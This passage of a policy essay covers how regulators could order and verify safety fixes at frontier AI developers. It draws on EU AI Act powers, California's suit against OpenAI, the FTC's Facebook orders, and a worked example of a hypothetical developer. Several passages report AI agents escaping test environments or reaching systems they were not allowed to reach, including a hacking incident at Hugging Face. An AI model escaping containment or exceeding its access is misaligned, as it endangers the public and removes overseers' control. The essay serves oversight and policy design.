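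The terms let the assessors see less than an employee could. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research because of security risks, technical difficulties or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. These details come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions come from the announcements.

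The terms also include some protections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told the team, Apollo Research can report the refusal, so readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

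The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because Altman pledged employee-level access and OpenAI has provided something less. Coombe's licensee similarly provided a pump on a trailer, but in that case the regulator had to accept the weaker version. OpenAI describes the current arrangement as a first phase, so it could still widen the access later.

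The length of each pilot limits what the evaluators can verify. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. An earlier investigation of the Hugging Face incident, by two METR staff and a colleague from another organisation, had only six days on site. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Apollo Research's four-month pilot should allow a more careful examination, but it will probably not end until March 2027.

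### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that lets a regulator require a specific fix from a frontier developer. It covers general-purpose AI models, which are versatile enough for other companies to build into many products. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

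Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request documents and other information from a provider. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the answers are insufficient or it suspects a serious risk. Article 93 then lets it require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

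The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several times what the NRC could collect by charging its maximum fine every day for a year.

The Commission can verify a fix as well as demand one, because it can request new documents or evaluate the model again. It may lack the staff to do this often. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. The Commission's power over a model that a developer uses only internally is also less clear. One of the models in the July incident was unreleased, and a recall would have no effect on a model that is not on the market.

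By early December 2026 the Commission had used the first of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two groups of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

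The first group covers much of what OpenAI promised in August, so the answers could help the Commission decide whether to order anything. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But as of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a corrective order, a binding commitment or a fine for a general-purpose model.

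Four months is not long for a new regulator to gather evidence, and ordering the wrong fix could do harm. But if the regulator waits, developers may conclude that it won't use its powers. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants active enforcement, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also faces pressure against enforcement from President Trump, who threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it fined Google under a different law.

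The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to systems such as those that employers use to select job applicants, and on 2 August 2027 to systems built into regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

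The EU extended the deadline mainly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. This is a fair reason for more time, as it was for the first extension for Japan's backup facilities. The EU changed the original deadline shortly before it arrived, so no company missed it, but later measurements of delay should still start from the original dates.

The same amendments banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on schedule on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A ban is easier to start on time than a duty to build something, so its timely start is weak evidence of how quickly companies will complete safety work.

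### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

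SB 53 therefore makes part of a voluntary framework legally binding, but only on the terms the developer has chosen. A developer can revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law would have required disclosure of a change like Anthropic's but would not have prevented it. It also doesn't give an official the power to order a particular repair or require an outside inspection to confirm that a repair works.

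Two other California bills dealt with who checks developers. As first introduced, SB 813 would have let private organisations designated by the state certify AI developers' models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in court. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and avoid certain conflicts of interest. It is unclear whether either became law. Neither bill as introduced would have let an official order a specific fix, though better auditors would make verification more reliable.

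New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and its main sanction is a fine. Illinois plans to require audits from 2028. An audit can reveal that a promised safeguard is missing, but it is unclear whether an Illinois official would have the power to make the developer install it.

Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside assessments but isn't legally binding. OpenAI says its embedded evaluators support its commitments under the accord. That may well be true, but the accord's promise of independent assessment is easier to keep than Altman's promise of employee-level access.

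| Law or agreement | Can an official order a specific fix? | Can an official verify it? | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, through documents and evaluations | Requests for information, no corrective order announced |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Yes, once they apply | Yes, once they apply | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
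| California SB 53 | No, but the attorney general can seek fines | Only to a limited extent, mainly from developers' reports | Any enforcement unclear |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, as introduced | No | Indirectly, through certifiers or auditors | Unclear whether either became law |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly fines | Mainly from plans and incident reports | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois audit requirement | Unclear | Through audits | Starts in 2028 |
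| White House accord | No | No, it relies on outside assessors | OpenAI cites it for its four pilots |

### California's attempt to get a court order

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

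If California wins, its suit would force OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A court order could also set deadlines and require an independent check of the work. OpenAI says it already has many of these safeguards, so an order's immediate effect might be to make existing promises binding and open them to inspection.

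The fines alone would be a weak threat. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, slightly more than the NRC's maximum for one violation on one day. A court could count many more violations, for example by counting each misleading statement separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

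OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The objection to being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic's and Meta's systems also reached places they shouldn't have, but it isn't much of a defence if OpenAI's own safeguards were inadequate. In a separate private suit, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations ask a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business.

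Neither case appears to have produced an order by early December 2026. Until a court or the European Commission issues a first corrective order, there is no binding deadline from which to measure delay, so nobody can say how often AI developers complete safety fixes they are ordered to make.

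## How completion could be enforced for AI developers

The first regulator to order a specific fix from a frontier developer will have to work out how to get the developer to finish it. Some of the nuclear experience applies directly, since an order to an AI developer also needs an original due date, a test for closure and a consequence for lateness. But AI developers differ from nuclear licensees in four ways that change how an order would work.

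Most AI developers hold no operating licence that expires, so regulators can't use a renewal to insist on overdue safety upgrades. Developers also replace their models within months, and a safeguard tuned to one model may not work on the next, whereas a new pump in a reactor stays in place when the reactor is refuelled.

Much of the work required of an AI developer consists of changes to software and procedures. A developer can rewrite its network rules in weeks, so it has less excuse for long delays than a company building a hardened cooling facility. But an engineer can ​undo those changes in minutes to speed up a test, and nobody outside the company would notice.

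Finally, AI regulators have little independent access to developers. The NRC has inspectors at every plant, while an AI regulator sees mostly what the developer sends it. The legal duties are also narrower for models that developers use internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models the company has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

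### The FTC's orders against Facebook

The closest precedent is a long dispute between Facebook, now Meta, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Like AI developers, Facebook had no licence to lose, changed its products constantly and controlled most of the evidence about its own compliance.

In November 2011 Facebook agreed to settle FTC charges that it had told users their information was private and then shared it with outside app developers. The order, which became final in 2012, prohibited misleading claims and required a privacy programme. According to *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, by the American privacy group EPIC, Facebook had to obtain an independent audit within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years.

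The audits missed the most important failure. The accounting firm PwC examined the two years to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to a redacted copy of the audit that EPIC (2018) obtained. By then, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million users. Facebook already knew this, and it is unclear whether the company told PwC.

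Facebook had also missed a date it set for itself. In April 2014 it promised to stop apps from collecting data about their users' friends, and it gave existing apps until April 2015. The FTC (2019) alleges that Facebook kept sharing such data until at least June 2018, more than three years after that deadline. PwC's favourable report covered almost two years of that delay.

PwC's next report, in June 2019, was much harsher. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* says PwC could not complete the audit, but would have concluded that the controls were not effective enough. By then the FTC had been publicly investigating Facebook for fifteen months, so the audit confirmed a problem the regulator was already pursuing.

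In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, then by far the largest privacy penalty ever. The penalty was about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, or roughly 27 days of revenue at that summer's rate. A penalty of that size can influence even a very rich company, but it came seven years after the order. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too weak.

The new order took effect in 2020 and improved the checking. Facebook still selected the outside assessor, but the FTC could approve or remove it, and the assessor had to do its own sampling and testing instead of relying on managers' statements. According to JD Supra, managers could not attend the assessor's meetings with a new privacy committee of the board. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter and could face personal penalties for a false certification.

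These changes seem to have produced a more candid assessment. The first assessment, covering October 2020 to April 2021, found gaps that together presented substantial risks to the public, according to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, issued in January 2025. The FTC responded in May 2023 by proposing a much stronger restriction, under which Meta could not release any new or modified product until an assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied and had no material gaps.

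Meta disputed the allegations, and said in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that it would have invested more than $5 billion in its privacy programme by the end of that year. It also went to court, arguing that the FTC had no power to rewrite the settlement. A district judge held that he had no jurisdiction, but an appeal court reversed that decision in May 2025. Writing for the appeal judges in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, Randolph (2025) said that the FTC's 2020 order was part of the district court's own order, so that court had to consider Meta's claims.

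*Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta was still arguing that the court, not the FTC, had authority over the settlement. The release restriction does not appear to have taken effect in the three and a half years since the FTC proposed it, which is longer than most AI models stay in use. A regulator that wants to hold back a developer's releases should therefore write that limit into the original order. If it tries to add the limit after the developer has failed to comply, they may spend years arguing over the regulator's powers.

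Meta's settlement with 29 states over harm to children, approved in August 2026, deals with another weakness. Meta and a committee of the states will choose the auditor together. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026), the auditor will publish summaries and review Meta's plans for correcting serious gaps. It is too early to know whether this will work better than the FTC's arrangement.

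### Releases and training runs as deadlines

A regulator could require an AI developer to close its overdue safety requirements before releasing a new model, much as a nuclear regulator might require a reactor's operator to do before renewing the reactor's licence. The regulator would keep a list of each developer's open requirements. This would put pressure on the developer several times a year, when delaying a release would lose it customers.

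*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* considers three options for a company that fails a voluntary review. The company could delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Even the paper's most demanding package requires a delay only until the company complies in key areas. That seems right, because a missing training record shouldn't delay a release that fixes a security flaw.

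A permanent body could run these checks. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Every frontier developer would have to follow its rules. Models, including those used only by the developer's own staff, would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing or stricter monitoring, while a government supervisor could suspend a model or impose large fines.

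An industry body could easily become too friendly to its members. Thomas would therefore give independent governors a majority on the board and let the supervisor act directly against developers. These measures would help, although the industry's representatives would also have to approve those governors.

The US government has shown that it can hold back a model. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI, criticises the government for blocking releases on "unspecified criteria". The threat of a block is credible, but developers can't complete requirements that the government hasn't specified.

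A check at release also comes too late for some hazards. An unreleased model took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, so such a check would not have prevented it. For hazards that arise during development, the regulator could require closure before the developer starts a large training run or first gives a new model access to tools.

Defining a large run is getting harder. Caputo (2025) cites growing evidence that developers can no longer rely on larger and larger initial training runs for progress, which would make such runs a weaker guide to where the danger is. But developers can identify their most important runs, as OpenAI did when it kept its largest planned run on hold in August 2026. A regulator could name the next such run in its order.

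The original due date should still apply if there is no release or training run. Otherwise a developer could leave a dangerous fault in a current model until the next one was ready.

### Requirements that outlast a model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. They illustrate the problem with covering particular models using SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Shortly before the governor vetoed it in September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding than many larger ones but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

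Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that companies change more slowly than models. A spending threshold could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. Thomas would let the supervisor designate some developers case by case, which could fill part of that gap.

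These proposals mainly concern whom the law covers, but the same idea would stop a fix from lapsing, because an order addressed to the developer would apply to every later model unless the regulator withdrew it. When a new model is released, the regulator could decide which closed items need another check. For example, a monitoring system tuned to one model's behaviour needs a new test for the next, while a locked server room needs little rechecking because it protects any model inside it.

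An order to an AI developer should also bind any company that buys or replaces it. X Corp., formerly Twitter, has asked the FTC to cancel a 2022 privacy order or terminate it by the end of 2026. National Law Review's *FTC Seeks Comment on X Corp. Petition* (2026) lists X Corp.'s reasons, including that the company the FTC sanctioned no longer exists and that ending the order would help American leadership in AI. A change of staff may be a good reason to check whether an order is still useful, but it shouldn't automatically cancel unfinished work.

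### Safety cases and outside reviewers

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on the long use of safety cases in other dangerous industries to suggest how AI developers should write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents it as an advantage that developers can change the argument as models and safeguards change. The paper does not settle when a developer should update the case after deployment.

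A regulator could make safety cases more useful for tracking completion by requiring developers to list the unfinished items in each one. Suppose a developer argues that its test agents can't attack anyone because they have no internet access. If an independent check of that isolation is overdue, the developer would have to report this in the safety case and explain what protects the public in the meantime. Once that interim measure expired, the developer could no longer rely on that part of the argument.

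However, the developer writes the case and may be good at making weak evidence sound convincing. The regulator should therefore use the case to decide what to test, and rely on the test results for closure.

Outside reviewers could do those tests, but their task needs to be defined carefully. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework is good enough. A company with a weak framework can pass a compliance review and still be dangerous. ARI argues that no existing law or current proposal requires developers' safety practices to be adequate. An order for a specific fix partly avoids this problem, because the regulator sets the standard for that fix.

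*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests turning a company's framework into a list of controls and checking each one. In its most thorough version, a large accounting firm and technical experts review the company together every 12 months. Pairing them is sensible, since PwC's experience with Facebook suggests that auditing skill alone isn't enough. But a developer may release several models in a year, so a new model should also trigger a review.

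American legislators have proposed requiring outside reviews of AI developers. A draft bill published in June 2026 would have required twice-yearly audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing centre, would have certified the auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, kept the idea of independent verification, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

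The bill's sponsor hoped for a vote in December, but it is unclear whether one will happen. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, legislators will have to reintroduce it. The new majority in both chambers seems eager to investigate AI companies, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that its plans for AI policy were still unclear.

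Certifying auditors would not be enough if developers could still choose the most lenient one. The regulator should assign the auditor and pay it from a common fund, as in the successful audit experiment in Gujarat. Thomas suggests funding his proposed body through a charge on companies that supply computing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also examines alternatives to developers paying their own auditors.

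A public register of overdue items, like the one proposed for reactors, would give readers more detail than the auditor's summaries in Meta's settlement, because it would show how late each item was.

### A worked example

Elmore is a hypothetical AI developer. In January 2028 one of its agents escapes from a cybersecurity test through a server that supplies software updates. The regulator orders Elmore to isolate all its test environments and pass an independent check.

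| Stage | What happens | Date in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Agent reaches the internet, and Elmore reports it | 10 January |
| Requirement | Regulator issues an order that covers current and future models | 1 February |
| Plan and date | Both sides agree to rebuild the network by 15 May and pass the check by 30 June | 15 February |
| Work | Elmore finishes the new network two weeks late | 29 May |
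| Verification | Reviewer finds another way out, and Elmore passes a second check after repairing it | 20 June and 18 July |
| Closure | Regulator closes the item, 25 days after the original due date | 25 July |

Until the item is closed, Elmore may test agents only on machines with no outside connection, with at most 50 running at once and a staff member watching. These limits protect the public and slow testing, which gives Elmore a reason to finish. If the item is still open on 1 July, the order requires Elmore to stop testing models with tools, except for the reviewer's checks, and bars it from releasing a new model. Elmore had planned to release Model 5 on 10 July, so it loses 15 days of sales by finishing late.

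For the closure test, the regulator assigns a reviewer, who picks 20 environments at random and adds the one that failed in January. Human specialists and Model 5 make 300 attempts to escape. Elmore passes only if no attempt reaches an outside address and Elmore's monitoring system raises an alert within 15 minutes of each attempt.

Even if 300 escape attempts in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level and assuming the attempts are independent. At that rate, a thousand agents trying once each could produce ten escapes. The reviewer therefore also inspects the network's settings and physical connections, which can rule out whole escape routes instead of sampling them.

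The pass applies to Model 5. Before Elmore gives Model 6 any tools in its ordinary test environments, the reviewer runs Model 6 as the attacker in a physically disconnected copy of those environments. This test might take only a few days, since most of the equipment hasn't changed. If Model 6 gets out of the test area, the regulator reopens the item and keeps the earlier dates in the record. The reviewer also makes unannounced visits between models, because Elmore's engineers could weaken the isolation without releasing a new model.

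### Objections

The most common objection is that AI changes too fast for fixed requirements. This is a good argument against prescribing particular software, which may be obsolete before the due date, but a weaker one against requiring a result. For example, "No test agent can reach the internet" means the same for Model 6 as for Model 5, even if Elmore has to achieve it differently. Other goals, such as preventing a model from deceiving its developer, are much harder to turn into a lasting test. For those, the regulator may have to replace the closure test for each new model and record that it has done so.

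Developers also worry, with reason, about trade secrets. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. It suggests logging every file a reviewer opens, keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room and limiting what each reviewer can see. Elmore's reviewer could do most of the review without seeing the model's weights. A developer that still refuses access should remain under the interim limit, so that it can't use secrecy to avoid the requirement.

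Competition from abroad is a stronger objection. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that companies might leave the British market if Britain imposed requirements they didn't already meet. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that frontier AI is harder to control than earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses because verification is difficult. A country with strict rules could slow its own developers while developers elsewhere carried on.

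That risk depends on the size of the requirement. Elmore's 15-day delay is unlikely to decide an international race, while a year-long halt might. Regulators of a large market can also apply their rules to foreign models. Thomas would prohibit American cloud companies from offering a foreign model that hadn't met the domestic standard. He concedes that a determined individual could still access such a model, but expects the rule to cover most business use.

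There may also be too few qualified reviewers. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. Suppose ten frontier developers each have two reviews a year, and each review takes a team of six two months. The work would need 20 full-time people and cost about $20 million a year, which is very little for this industry. Finding 20 experts who don't have ties to any of the ten companies would be much harder. The regulator should therefore start with a few serious requirements, since it may not be able to audit everything well.

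Finally, regulators risk turning immature ideas into binding standards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* expects that convincing safety cases for future systems will need significant research breakthroughs, so a detailed standard written today might reward paperwork or the wrong safeguard. Caution is sensible for requirements that depend on unsolved research, but regulators could start with fixes engineers already know how to make, such as disconnecting a computer from the internet and checking that it stays disconnected.
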